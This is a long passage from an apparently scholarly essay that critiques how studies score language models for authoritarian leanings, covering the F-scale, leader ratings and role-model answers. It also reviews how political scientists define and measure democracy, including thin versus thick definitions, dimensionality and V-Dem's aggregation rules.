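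Climbing the ladder to a concept that covers all four rows would require an attribute that they share. The best candidate is probably some connection with unchecked power, but that is too broad to measure a leaning, since a history of Stalinism and a court that convicts a dictator also have such a connection.

States, leaders, attitudes and answers can hardly share enough attributes for family resemblance to justify giving them one label. Elections and courts are features of a state but not of a questionnaire answer, and a state has no opinion about whether children should obey their parents. Psychologists can link them differently, by arguing that deferential people may be more willing to support authoritarian governments. But this is a claim about cause and effect. Even if it is true, it means that deference predicts support for authoritarian government, not that they are the same thing.

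A radial category looks more promising, with the authoritarian state at the centre and the leader, the supporter and the flattering text around it. However, *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research* (2009) distinguishes a kind of democracy, such as parliamentary democracy, from a diminished subtype, which has only some of democracy's parts. An answer on the F-scale is neither a kind of authoritarian state nor an authoritarian state with a part missing. The nearest precedent, the change of noun in the debate about Brazil, supports only a modest use of the word "authoritarian". Researchers may speak of authoritarian states, leaders, attitudes and texts, as long as they do not treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

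### From approving of a leader to leaning authoritarian

The leader test depends on exactly that step. Suppose a model gives mostly favourable answers about the head of an authoritarian state. To conclude that the model leans authoritarian, we need five further premises:

1. The favourable answers express approval.
2. The leader's state is authoritarian.
3. A leader who heads an authoritarian state is an authoritarian.
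4. The model approves of the leader because of how the leader gained or uses power.
5. Approval on those grounds extends to authoritarian rule in general.

The first is doubtful even apart from acquiescence, because several of the 39 questions are partly factual. A dissident could answer yes when asked whether the leader is a good communicator, can get things done and is willing to make hard decisions. The second depends on the country ratings and their margins of error.

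The third premise applies a label for a set of institutions to a person. The clearest example is Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whom four of the eight models named among their five favourite leaders in English. Each of those results counts as approval of an authoritarian. Even if "electoral autocracy" correctly describes a country at war and under martial law, it does not describe Zelenskyy's political convictions, still less those of a model that names him as a favourite.

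The inference fails at the fourth premise. A model can approve of a ruler who holds no elections because of the country's schools, diplomacy or growth, just as someone can admire a surgeon who smokes without being in favour of smoking. The test cannot distinguish between these reasons, since none of its 39 questions mentions elections, courts or the press. Omitting these topics was a sensible precaution against loaded questions, but it also removed the attributes that distinguish democratic from authoritarian regimes.

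The researchers compare average ratings over large groups of leaders and don't infer anything from a single one. Averaging should cancel out the other influences on a model's ratings if those influences are unrelated to the type of regime. But if autocracies are poorer on average, or more often at war, a model whose ratings depend only on living standards and peace will still rate democratic leaders higher. It would appear to lean democratic even though democracy itself had no effect on its ratings, so the inference is unsafe in both directions.

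The researchers also published each model's five highest-rated and five lowest-rated leaders, and these lists suggest that something besides regime type affects the ratings. Across the eight models in English, leaders labelled authoritarian fill all 40 places at the bottom, most often Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, and 20 of the 40 at the top. About half of all the labelled leaders are authoritarian, so they appear at the top about as often as they would if the label made no difference. The low ratings seem to reflect something that is common among the worst-rated autocrats, such as military takeovers or economic collapse, and absent among others with the same label. These lists show only the extremes, and the average ratings do differ by label, but if the models simply rated unelected rulers lower, there would not be so many autocrats at the top.

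### Hard cases

Four models in English and five in Mandarin rank Mohamed bin Zayed, the hereditary ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the United Arab Emirates, among their top five leaders. The label "authoritarian" is correct here, because his country is a closed autocracy. But in Mandarin, DeepSeek ranks him in its top five and Mswati III of Eswatini, another ruling monarch, in its bottom five. Both men inherited power in closed autocracies, so the difference must come from something else. A high ranking for one monarch is therefore poor evidence that a model favours monarchy.

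Some national founders later banned the opposition. Kwame Nkrumah led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957 and made it a one-party state in 1964. If a language model names him as a Ghanaian role model, the reason may be his part in independence, his one-party rule or neither. The judge model had to label people in government and people in opposition by different rules, and Nkrumah was in both positions at different times. It also had to identify the regime type that prevailed for most of a figure's active years, so the label can depend on which year it counts as the first.

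Two living independence leaders give the leader test some support. Xanana Gusmão governs East Timor, an electoral democracy, and Isaias Afwerki governs Eritrea, a closed autocracy. Llama and DeepSeek in Mandarin, and Claude in English, all put Gusmão in their top five and Afwerki in their bottom five. This could be explained by a preference for democracy or by a preference for leaders whose citizens are not fleeing conscription, and two leaders are too few to tell which explanation is right.

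Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 and shut down its Congress in 1992. Collier and Levitsky call him the most extreme of several Latin American presidents who ruled by decree and bypassed their legislatures. Some scholars responded by adding checks on the executive to their definition of democracy, but few others adopted the change. Collier and Levitsky suggest that such a government can still meet a minimal standard for democracy if it keeps holding elections, generally respects civil liberties and the legislature, and leaves opposition parties alone. Peru failed that standard in 1992. Fujimori went from democratically elected president to authoritarian one within two years, and Grok's answer naming him as a role model could refer to either period.

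Daniel Ortega returned to power in Nicaragua through an election in 2006 and later jailed his rivals. Qwen named him as a role model, which counts towards an authoritarian leaning. In English, it also rated him among its five least favoured leaders in the world, which counts against one. At least one of these answers, more likely the role-model answer, does not measure what the study takes it to measure.

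In a post about the study, *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs*, the researchers recall that one of them was surprised to see ChatGPT offer Nicolae Ceaușescu as a Romanian role model. They conclude from the share of authoritarian figures in the answers that even models with a reputation for good behaviour "display measurable authoritarian leanings". But they also suspect that the models took "role model" to mean an important person. If so, a list containing Ceaușescu is still a bad answer, and a teacher would be right to worry about it. However, the models misunderstood the question, and their answer doesn't express approval that would suggest an authoritarian leaning.

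### Could the tests still share a common core?

The best defence of a single score is that every indicator in social science is imperfect, and combining several may cancel out their separate faults. The F-scale does have too much about honour and discipline, prosperity does affect the leader test, and fame does affect the role-model test. On this view, if a model's scores on all three still rise and fall together, they must have a common cause. Piedrahita and colleagues argue along these lines when they cite consistent results across the three tests as evidence of a pervasive bias.

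The table below uses their published figures for a rough check. It ranks the eight models from most to least authoritarian on each test and correlates the rankings. A smaller gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders counts as more authoritarian. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. The last column ranks the models by how far each moved in the authoritarian direction between English and Mandarin.

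| Tests compared | English | Mandarin | Change between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-scale and leader gap | −0.38 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| F-scale and role models | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Leader gap and role models | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. No correlation for English alone or Mandarin alone is that high. In English, Claude is the least authoritarian model on the F-scale and the third most authoritarian on each of the other tests. There is therefore no sign that the tests agree about which models are more authoritarian, though moderate agreement could easily go undetected with so few models.

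The changes between languages are more favourable to the defence. In Mandarin, the gap between leaders tended to narrow most in the models whose F-scale scores rose most. Acquiescence could produce this correlation, but it could not explain the weaker one between changes in the F-scale and role-model tests. The second correlation is weaker largely because of Ministral, by far the smallest model, and rises from 0.36 to 0.86 without it. Excluding a model after seeing the results can bias the correlation, so the higher figure is a reason to collect more data and not yet a finding. Some models may also be less consistent across languages on every subject, not only politics.

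Researchers could easily get better evidence by running the three tests on several dozen models, with balanced statements and, as a control, some non-political questions in both languages. If the tests share a common core, their results should still agree after subtracting each model's general inconsistency and readiness to agree. Researchers could also extend an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, who raised Grok 4's F-scale score by telling it to take authoritarian positions but did not repeat the leader and role-model tests under the same instruction. All three tests would at least be sensitive to the same thing if the instruction also made Grok view autocrats more favorably in general and name more of them as role models, but not if its opinion of Mohamed bin Zayed and its list of famous Romanians stayed the same.

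## Thin and thick definitions of democracy

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how much to include in the definition of democracy. Thin definitions require little beyond contested elections, while thick ones add rights, limits on the executive, participation or equality. The dispute matters because the second premise behind a single score for language models is that the definition of democracy is fixed. If the definition changes, two models can swap places on the scale even though their answers stay the same.

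### From contested elections to equality

The thinnest definition in wide use comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described democracy as a system that selects its rulers through competitive elections. Adam Przeworski and other researchers made this more precise. *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) counts an election as contested only if the governing party could lose, whoever wins can take office, and the winner will have to face further elections of the same kind. The election that El Salvador's dictator announced in 1929 did not meet these conditions. His decree called it the country's first free and honest election but also put soldiers in the polling places "in case the Opposition wins".

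Applying these conditions can change first impressions. Argentina banned its largest party from the 1963 election, yet most people regard the resulting government as democratic because the winner received only 26.2 per cent of the vote and could have lost. Mexico did not meet the conditions until late in the twentieth century, even though it banned no party, because everyone knew which party would win.

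Robert Dahl's concept of polyarchy, the basis of V-Dem's electoral index, is thicker because it adds inclusive citizenship and the freedoms of expression, information and association. V-Dem's codebook defines four further principles of democracy.

| Conception | Central idea | How a country with contested elections can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Contested elections | Voters can remove the government | It can't |
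| Electoral (polyarchy) | Elections make rulers responsive to citizens | Many adults have no vote, or independent media can't operate |
| Liberal | Law and institutions protect individuals and minorities from the state and the majority | The government ignores the courts |
| Participatory | Citizens take part directly as well as through representatives | Civic groups are weak and referendums are unknown |
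| Deliberative | Public reasoning about the common good guides decisions | Leaders give no reasons and consult nobody |
| Egalitarian | All social groups have equal protection, resources and access to power | Poor schooling and health keep some groups out of politics |

V-Dem's four thicker indices all include the electoral index, so a country can't make up for having no elections by being equal or consultative. An earlier version of the scheme, from 2011, also had a majoritarian principle (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg 2018, *Why Choice Matters*). The principles can conflict. For example, a court that strikes down a popular law serves the liberal principle but goes against the majoritarian one.

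### The case for a thin definition

Researchers often want to know what democracy causes, but a thick definition can make this impossible to test. If democracy includes economic equality, democracies have more equal incomes by definition, as Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland point out in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (2010). If the definition leaves equality out, researchers can test whether democracy reduces inequality, and may find that it does not. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), Przeworski called it the biggest disappointment that democracies do not reduce social and economic inequality.

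Thin definitions are also easier to apply, because they leave little to judgement. But Cheibub and his co-authors have trouble classifying countries where the ruling party never loses, since a popular government that would accept defeat looks just like one that wouldn't. They sometimes use later events to decide. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 and left office after losing in 1993, so they count Japan as a democracy throughout. Malaysia's governing party closed parliament and rewrote the rules after falling short of an absolute majority in 1969, so they count Malaysia as a dictatorship.

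Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, also argues that contested elections would be worth defending even if they achieved nothing except peace. Imagine two hostile camps that toss a coin every few years to decide which of them governs. The coin gives no one a reason to govern well. But suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the winner takes 60 per cent of what there is to share and the loser 40, while fighting would bring each side 45 on average because war destroys some of it. The loser would gain 5 by fighting now, but can expect 50 from each later toss, so waiting pays if there are enough tosses to come. In Przeworski's notation, the loser accepts defeat if

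(1 − x) + V > R

where x is the winner's share, V is what the loser expects from all later rounds, and R is what it expects from rebellion. The winner faces a similar calculation when deciding whether to toss again. Voting adds something to the coin, because the count shows both sides how many people might resist them.

Critics of thin definitions object that a country can hold elections and still be undemocratic in other ways. Philippe Schmitter and Terry Lynn Karl, writing in 1991, called the mistake of overlooking this the "fallacy of electoralism", and The Loop's *Control over militaries is the forgotten landmark of democracy after imperialism* makes a similar objection about civilian control of the army. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2017), in *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects*, give the example of Polity, which rates the United States as fully democratic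 throughout the twentieth century, although women had no national right to vote until 1920 and southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for decades after that.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the thin definition as Przeworski states it. The Russian propagandist Mikhail Leontiev has asked what is undemocratic about a force with overwhelming support winning elections. Przeworski answers in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024) that Vladimir Putin made his own removal impossible, which violates even the thin definition. Przeworski adds that people can't choose freely without civil and political rights, neutral election officials and predictable law. With those prerequisites included, however, the thin definition begins to resemble Dahl's.

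### The case for a thick definition

An elected government can pack the courts, let its friends buy up the broadcasters and harass reporters for years before it becomes unable to lose an election. A liberal definition captures this damage as it happens, but a thin one may capture it only at the end. If a leader abolishes contested elections, Cheibub and colleagues reclassify that leader's whole time in office as a dictatorship. A similar rule for incumbents who close the legislature and rewrite the electoral rules would make Alberto Fujimori's government a dictatorship from 1990, although Fujimori did not shut Peru's Congress until 1992. That may be the right classification for a historian, but Peruvians could not have used it in 1991 because it depends on what Fujimori did the following year.

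Przeworski concedes that some manoeuvres are hard to judge by thin criteria. For example, Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both helped citizens living abroad to vote. They described this as an extension of political rights, but they did it to win votes, which worked for Erdoğan and backfired on Berlusconi.

People disagree about what belongs in a thick definition of democracy. Munck, in *What is democracy?*, proposes that democracy combines political freedom with political equality, and applies this standard to how governments make decisions as well as how they win office. Others would add social justice or national independence. Alvarez and colleagues observe that under many definitions no country is a democracy. Two thick definitions can also score the same policy in opposite ways. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index lowers a country's score for compulsory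 voting, which restricts individual choice, but Coppedge and colleagues point out that compulsory voting also raises turnout, so a participatory index could reasonably raise the score.

Przeworski gives two harder test cases. Poland's Law and Justice party, which opposed abortion and gay rights, won majorities in reasonably free elections. France's parliament passed an immigration law that Przeworski calls racist and repulsive, but that about 70 per cent of French survey respondents supported. Someone whose definition of democracy includes equality will call these policies undemocratic, while someone with a thin definition can oppose them just as strongly but has to criticize them in other terms.

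The argument about circularity seems the more important one for scoring language models. If the definition of an authoritarian leaning includes the belief that some groups should dominate others, researchers cannot use the score to test whether models whose answers favour strongmen also give answers that favour inequality. A thin definition is therefore the better basis for a headline number. But under a thin definition, a model would get full marks even if its answers supported elections and accepted a president who ignores the courts, so researchers would have to report support for limits on power separately.

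### What lies at the other end of the scale

Alvarez and colleagues treat dictatorship as a leftover category and suggest that "not democracy" might be a better name for it. Which regimes fall into this category depends on which feature of democracy a definition puts first. They identify three contrasts in modern political thought. Montesquieu opposed limited government to despotism. Hans Kelsen opposed people who make their own laws to people who live under laws made by others. Schumpeter and Dahl opposed competition for power to a monopoly on power. For most of its time as a British colony, Hong Kong had independent courts and a governor appointed by London, so it did well by Montesquieu's standard and badly by the other two.

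Some scholars want to define autocracy by the features it has rather than those it lacks. Juan Linz did so in the 1960s with Franco's Spain in mind. Linz's authoritarian regimes had, among other features, limited pluralism, no elaborate ideology, little mass mobilisation, and a leader or small group whose power had ill-defined limits. Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke (2021), in *Autocracy*, propose a shorter definition, "politically exclusive rule", in which one group monopolises the state and other groups have no regular way to share executive power or replace the ruling group. They put regimes that are neither autocracies in this sense nor electoral democracies in a third category.

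Their example is Zambia, which had held ten multiparty elections since independence in 1964, with six peaceful transfers of power between presidents. Cheibub and colleagues classify it as a dictatorship from 1964 through the end of their data, while another leading dataset has it switching between democracy and dictatorship. A third category would also affect Piedrahita and colleagues' leader test, which labels Narendra Modi and Viktor Orbán authoritarian, along with Xi Jinping. Anderson and colleagues warn against treating India under Modi or Hungary under Orbán as a full-blown autocracy. If researchers moved both leaders to a middle group, approval of them would no longer count as approval of authoritarians.

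Even clear autocracies differ in who holds power. Cheibub and colleagues divide them into monarchic, military and civilian dictatorships. The political scientist Barbara Geddes distinguishes rule by a party, the armed forces or one person, and later versions of her classification add monarchy. A ruling party's committees can replace a leader, and so can military officers. Officers can also return to the barracks, which helps explain why military governments in trouble often negotiate an exit from power. A personal ruler has usually removed everyone who could object, while a monarch depends on a family and its rules of succession.

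Someone can favour one of these and detest the others. The F-scale's statement that the country needs devoted leaders more than laws is mostly about personal rule. A believer in collective leadership by a disciplined party could firmly disagree with it, and that answer would count as democratic.

Other alternatives to elections fit the scale even less well. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, and Aristotle considered selection by lot democratic and election oligarchic. Someone who wants to replace parliament with a random sample of citizens rejects contested elections in order to spread power more equally. Rule by experts may mean a cabinet of economists that parliament can dismiss, or a planning board that answers to no one. In Iran, a council of clerics and jurists vets the candidates before voters choose among them. The World Values Survey, an international survey of public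 attitudes, has separate questions about experts, religious law, army rule and strong leaders. Adding up the answers into one index, as Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik do, loses the differences between these alternatives.

### People who call obedience democracy

People who say they support democracy can mean different things by it, though survey researchers long assumed they meant roughly the same thing. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, checked this assumption using World Values Survey interviews with about 75,000 people in 60 countries from 2010 to 2014. Interviewers read out possible features of democracy and asked how essential each one was, from 1 to 10. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents gave free elections at least 8, but 37 per cent gave at least 8 to "People obey their rulers", 21 per cent to the army taking over from an incompetent government, and 18 per cent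 to religious authorities having the final say on the laws.

More than a fifth of respondents scored high on both the three liberal items (free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women) and the three authoritarian ones. Authoritarian notions of democracy were only weakly correlated (0.14) with a stated preference for authoritarian rule. When asked about each kind of rule directly, 54 per cent of those who embraced the authoritarian items preferred democratic to authoritarian rule, compared with 63 per cent of those who rejected them. Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017) conclude that where people expect little of democracy, their support for it can be a sign that they accept authoritarian rule as legitimate.

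These figures probably overstate the confusion. "People obey their rulers" could describe citizens who pay taxes to a government they voted against, which democracy requires. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content, may also explain some of the overlap between the two sets of items. Dalton's *Understanding Democracy* reports that most people mentioned freedoms and rights when asked to define democracy in their own words. In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, Welzel and Kirsch wrote that wherever democracy is widely supported but absent, most people misunderstand it in authoritarian ways. The abstract of the published version, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), is milder and describes people's understanding as ambiguous, with authoritarian notions mixed in and sometimes dominant. However, a fifth of respondents considered army rule essential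 to democracy, which is much harder to explain away than obedience.

Welzel and Kirsch conclude that rejecting the authoritarian items is more informative than approving of the liberal ones, because almost everyone approves of the liberal ones. The same may be true of language models, since all six in Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's study scored at or near the maximum on the Pew questions about rights and institutions.

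### China's official definition

Brunkert (2022), in *Overselling democracy claiming legitimacy*, cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the world's constitutions claim democratic rule. China's government has gone further and published a rival account of what democracy is, in the State Council Information Office's December 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (2021).

The account starts from the people's status as "masters of the country", which a summary by the Henan government (2021) calls the essence of people's democracy. China's system, "whole-process people's democracy", is supposed to combine good procedures with good results, and direct with indirect democracy. "Whole-process" means that people take part continuously, through consultation and oversight as well as voting. Xi Jinping made the same case at a party conference in October 2021, arguing that a democracy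 is not genuine if it wakes the people to vote and then lets them go dormant. NPC Observer's *Readout of October 2021 Central Conference* (2021) reports that the phrase "whole-process people's democracy" then spread through official discourse.

The white paper says that state power in China serves the people "rather than capital", according to China Daily's *Chinese people enjoy extensive, tangible democratic rights*. The paper's evidence includes policies that meet people's hopes for a better life. The Communist Party leads the system throughout, and Xinhua's *White paper expounds on China's whole-process people's democracy under CPC leadership* (2021) describes whole-process democracy as the party's creation.

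Critics regard this as an abuse of the word. Democracy Paradox's *Faux Democracy* (2022), discussing such claims by Russia and China, quotes two Freedom House authors who wrote that "misappropriation of the word is a testament to democracy's appeal." China is clearly not a democracy by Schumpeter's definition, since voters directly elect only the lowest levels of people's congress and no party may compete with the Communist Party for national power. China has eight other legal parties, but they accept the Communist Party's leadership. Alvarez and colleagues counted a similar arrangement in communist Poland as one party: several parties sat in parliament, but voters saw a single list of candidates.

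V-Dem's thick definitions, like the white paper, value participation between elections and an equal share in power. But V-Dem adds these to contested elections, while the white paper puts them under the leadership of a party that voters can't remove. A definition based on results also needs someone to judge the results. If citizens can neither publish harsh criticism freely nor vote the government out, the government largely judges its own success. High satisfaction in opinion polls wouldn't prove that the country is democratic, since people can be content with rulers they can't replace.

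Designers of a language model test have to account for this usage even if they reject it. A model trained on much official Chinese text could praise democracy and one-party leadership in the same answer and treat them as compatible. Translating a question about "democracy" into Mandarin may therefore change its meaning. It is safer to ask about the institution itself, for example whether a governing party should hand over power after losing an election.

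### A hypothetical example: two models under three definitions

Suppose a test measures support for three things on a scale from 0 to 100. Model A scores 90 on elections, 30 on judicial limits on the government and 90 on economic equality. Model B scores 80 on elections, 90 on judicial limits and 30 on equality. The models and scores are invented. The table gives each model's score under three definitions of democracy, using a simple average where a definition has two parts.

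| Definition of democracy | Model A | Model B | More democratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections only | 90 | 80 | A |
| Elections and judicial limits | 60 | 85 | B |
| Elections and economic equality | 90 | 55 | A |

With the same answers from both models, A leads by 10 points, trails by 25 or leads by 35, depending on the definition. A small change in the mix of questions can also change which model leads. On a questionnaire with six questions about elections and one about the courts, all weighted equally, the two models would tie at about 81. One more question about the courts would put B ahead by 82.5 to 75. Whoever decides how many questions to ask on each subject is in effect choosing a definition of democracy, perhaps without noticing.

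Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's study included more than three times as many questions about dominance between social groups as about ways of governing a country. Piedrahita and colleagues base their country labels on a stated definition of democracy, but the F-scale is not based on one.

Designers can prevent the problem by writing down, before they collect any answers, which attributes they count as democratic, which of these are indispensable, which questions measure each attribute and how much weight each attribute gets. They also need to say what the low end of the scale stands for, whether that is one-party rule, military rule or the absence of elections, and how they will score a model that prefers choosing officials by lot. If they publish the score for each attribute along with the total, a reader who holds a different definition can recalculate the ranking.

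## Whether democracy and authoritarianism form one dimension

If the parts of democracy always rose and fell together, every mix of questions would rank the models in the same order, and it would hardly matter how many questions a test asked about each part. The invented models A and B changed places in the ranking only because each was strong where the other was weak. The third premise behind a single score is that such mixed cases are rare or unimportant, so every case can be placed on one line from authoritarian to democratic.

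### What the claim amounts to

Democracy and authoritarianism can form one dimension in a conceptual or a statistical sense. In the conceptual sense, more of one component can make up for less of another. A country with clean elections and a censored press may then get the same score as a country with a free press and rigged elections, without the score omitting any difference that matters. In the statistical sense, a single latent variable accounts for how the components vary together across cases. Researchers can't observe this variable, so they test for it using the correlations between components.

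Two things can be correlated without one being able to substitute for the other, and they can be substitutes without being correlated. Tall people tend to be heavier, but extra weight doesn't help anyone reach a high shelf. Wages and rental income may be uncorrelated across households, but a pound of either adds the same amount to a household's income. So even a very strong correlation between clean elections and press freedom would not show that one can substitute for the other.

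### Contestation and inclusion

Robert Dahl thought a regime had to be placed on two dimensions. Contestation is how freely opponents can compete with the government, and inclusion is how much of the population may take part. Nineteenth-century Britain had hard-fought elections in which most adults could not vote, while in the Soviet Union nearly every adult could vote, usually for the only candidate. Anyone who ranks the two by how democratic they were overall has to decide how much weight to give contestation relative to inclusion.

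Coppedge, Alvarez and Maldonado (2008), in *Contestation and Inclusiveness, 1950-2000*, looked for these dimensions in the indices. They took 13 to 15 indicators from Freedom House, Polity and several other datasets, covering most of the world's countries, and reduced them to two statistical components. These components captured 75 per cent of the variation, and the researchers argue that they correspond to contestation and inclusion.

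Other results favour a single dimension. The US National Research Council reviewed democracy indices for the American government's foreign aid agency. Its chapter *Measuring Democracy* reports an analysis of twelve components from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, in which one factor explained 83 per cent of the variance and a second added only 7 percentage points. But none of the twelve is specifically about who may vote, so the analysis had little chance of finding inclusion as a separate dimension. The council also suspected that experts had rated each component by their general impression of the country, which would make the components look more alike than they are.

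In *Democracy as a Latent Variable* (2008), Shawn Treier and Simon Jackman modelled democracy as one latent variable behind Polity's indicators. They found enough measurement error to affect the conclusions of studies that use Polity scores. This is evidence about the scale's precision, but it doesn't test whether democracy has a second dimension, because their model assumes only one and Polity leaves out how much of the population can vote.

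V-Dem's data suggest why the answers differ. *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) correlates the five components of the electoral democracy index, first over all years since 1900 and then over election years only.

| Pair of components | All years | Election years |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and freedom of association | 0.92 | 0.92 |
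| Clean elections and freedom of association | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Clean elections and elected officials | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Suffrage and freedom of association | 0.41 | 0.15 |

Over all years, a one-dimensional model fits these data decently. In election years it fits very badly, and a two-dimensional model does much better. This is partly because a country that suspends elections gets a zero for both clean elections and multiparty competition, which makes the components more correlated. Among countries that held elections, many communist and post-communist states gave everyone a vote and filled offices by election without letting anyone compete.

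Whether democracy has one dimension depends on which countries and years a researcher includes. It also depends on where scholars draw the line between contestation and participation, since *A Short History of Contestation and Participation* finds that definitions of the two overlap.

The evidence for language models is much thinner, and nobody has yet shown that one dimension describes their answers well. The six models in Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's study barely differed on the questions about rights and institutions, so their answers vary too little to show whether support for elections goes with support for courts among models. According to *AuAu*, the three-part structure that psychologists expect in people's authoritarian attitudes fits models' answers poorly.

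### How an index combines its parts

In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen divided building a democracy index into three tasks. *Conceptualization* means deciding which attributes belong to democracy, without including too many or too few or counting any twice. *Measurement* means choosing indicators and scales, preferably with several indicators for each attribute and sources that others can check. *Aggregation* means combining the scores by a rule that matches the theory of how the attributes are related. Munck and Verkuilen concluded that no existing index did all three satisfactorily.

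Newer indices still have trouble separating what democracy is from what supports it. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, criticise the Economist Intelligence Unit for counting citizens' trust in democratic institutions and their interest in politics as part of democracy. The Unit argues that democracy withers without them, but that makes them causes of democracy rather than parts of it.

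How an index should combine its parts into one score depends on whether they are symptoms of the thing being measured or ingredients of it. Answers on an intelligence test are treated as symptoms, because psychologists suppose that one ability produces good answers to many different questions. Life expectancy, education and income are ingredients in the United Nations' Human Development Index, because together they make up development as the index defines it. Averaging suits symptoms, since each is a fallible sign of the same thing and the errors partly cancel. If an ingredient is indispensable, an average is misleading, because high scores on the other parts can hide its absence.

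Scholars disagree about which of these democracy's components are. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen expects rights and liberties to fall when democracy declines, as symptoms would. The political scientist Gary Goertz replies that competitive elections are not a symptom of democracy but part of what it is. Teorell and colleagues found support for both positions in the literature, so they built an index of each kind and took the average of the two. The additive half is a weighted average:

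additive = (elected officials + suffrage) / 8 + (clean elections + association + expression) / 4

The other half multiplies the same five components, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

multiplicative = elected officials × suffrage × clean elections × association × expression

The electoral democracy index is then

index = ½ × additive + ½ × multiplicative

V-Dem (2026) still lists the two halves of its electoral index, a weighted average and a strict multiplication, and Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* also describes the result as halfway between the two.

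The additive and multiplicative halves of the index each make up for a weakness in the other. Universal suffrage means little if officials invent the results, and multiplication reflects this because a zero in any component makes the product zero. But a transition to democracy often begins when a government lifts censorship and legalises parties, before the first free election. A product would stay at zero during that period, while an average would rise. In the additive half, elected officials and suffrage have half the weight of the other components because dictatorships can easily adopt them as a façade.

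A simplified example with equal weights shows how much the rule matters. One imaginary country scores 0.8 on all five components, and another scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth.

| Component scores | Average | Lowest score | Product | Half average, half product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The two countries are equally democratic by the average, but only the first scores above 0.5 under V-Dem's compromise, the threshold that Regimes of the World sets for an electoral democracy. V-Dem's actual weights give the same result. A country with a zero on suffrage or elected officials can score at most 0.44, and one with a zero on any of the other three components can score at most 0.38, so no country that entirely lacks a component can reach 0.5.

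Multiplication is also flawed, because the product falls as the number of components grows. Ten components of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, although a country with these scores is no worse in any respect than the first country in the table. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem but ignores the country's other scores.

### Averaging 30 or 39 answers

Piedrahita and colleagues use plain averages for both the F-scale and the leader questions. Suppose a model strongly agreed with five of the F-scale's statements and strongly disagreed with the other 25. Its score would be (5 × 6 + 25 × 1) / 30, or 1.83, lower than Claude's 1.89, which was the lowest of the eight models in English. If the five statements were the ones closest to politics, this model would hold authoritarian views about government and still score as more democratic than all eight.

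A defender of the F-scale can answer that its statements are meant as symptoms of one personality, so few people would give such a mixture of answers. That was a reasonable hypothesis about people, but applying it to a language model would require separate evidence, because developers can train a model to reject statements on one subject without changing what it writes about another.

Averaging is easier to defend for the 39 questions about a leader, since most of them plausibly reflect a general opinion of that person. Averaging again over all the leaders in a group is harder to justify, because a model that rated half the world's autocrats very favorably and the other half equally unfavorably would get an average of 0, the same as a model that rated all of them neutrally.

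Multiplying the scores on 30 questions would be worse than averaging them. If 1 is the most democratic answer, a model that scored 0.9 on every question would get a total of about 0.04, and one misunderstood question could bring the total close to zero. V-Dem's procedure is a better precedent. Its eight indicators of freedom of expression are closely related, so V-Dem combines them into one component before applying the half-and-half rule to the components. A test of models could likewise average ten questions about elections and ten about courts, then apply the rule to the two averages so that a high score on one doesn't hide a very low score on the other.

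*AuAu* uses two aggregation rules. When a questionnaire separates aggression, submission and conventionalism, it averages the three scores. In realistic writing tasks, it counts a reply as authoritarian if a judge model finds any one of the three. A model that always expressed conventionalism and never the other two would score 33 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second. The second rule makes sense for catching potentially harmful replies, but its percentages are hard to compare with those from the first.

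### Dichotomies and degrees

Even a good scale leaves open whether it should have a cutoff. In *Democracy and Dichotomies*, Collier and Adcock (1999) review the long debate between scholars who grade regimes on a scale and those who sort them into two groups.

Bollen and the political scientist Robert Jackman hold that democracy is always a matter of degree. Sartori dismissed this as "degreeism". He argued that political systems are wholes whose parts work together, so a country either is a democracy or is not, just as a person is either married or single. Alvarez and colleagues compare democracy to pregnancy, which can be more or less advanced, and say that no country can be half-democratic. Both they and Sartori accept degrees of democracy, but only among countries that already qualify as democracies.

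Collier and Adcock doubt that the concept of democracy itself determines whether to measure it as a two-way division or by degrees. "Alive" and "dead" also looked like a clean division until doctors needed the term "brain dead". They think the choice should depend on what a researcher wants to find out. Someone studying transitions to democracy needs a dividing line to date each transition. Someone studying wars may lose information by drawing one, since Zachary Elkins found that a graded measure of democracy reveals effects on whether countries start wars that a two-way division misses. Other findings have depended on where researchers put the line, so Collier and Adcock recommend reporting results for more than one.

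A dividing line also exaggerates small differences. V-Dem warns that a case just above the line may resemble one just below it more than it resembles those at the top of its own category. Munck and colleagues object in particular to choosing a point on a finished scale as the border of democracy. They would start with a difference in kind, such as whether voters can remove the government, and then measure degrees.

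Piedrahita and colleagues combine the two approaches, since they describe a spectrum but merge the four Regimes of the World types into two for the leader test. Two types are enough for a study that only tests whether models treat democracies differently from all other regimes, but merging hides any distinction a model makes within either group.

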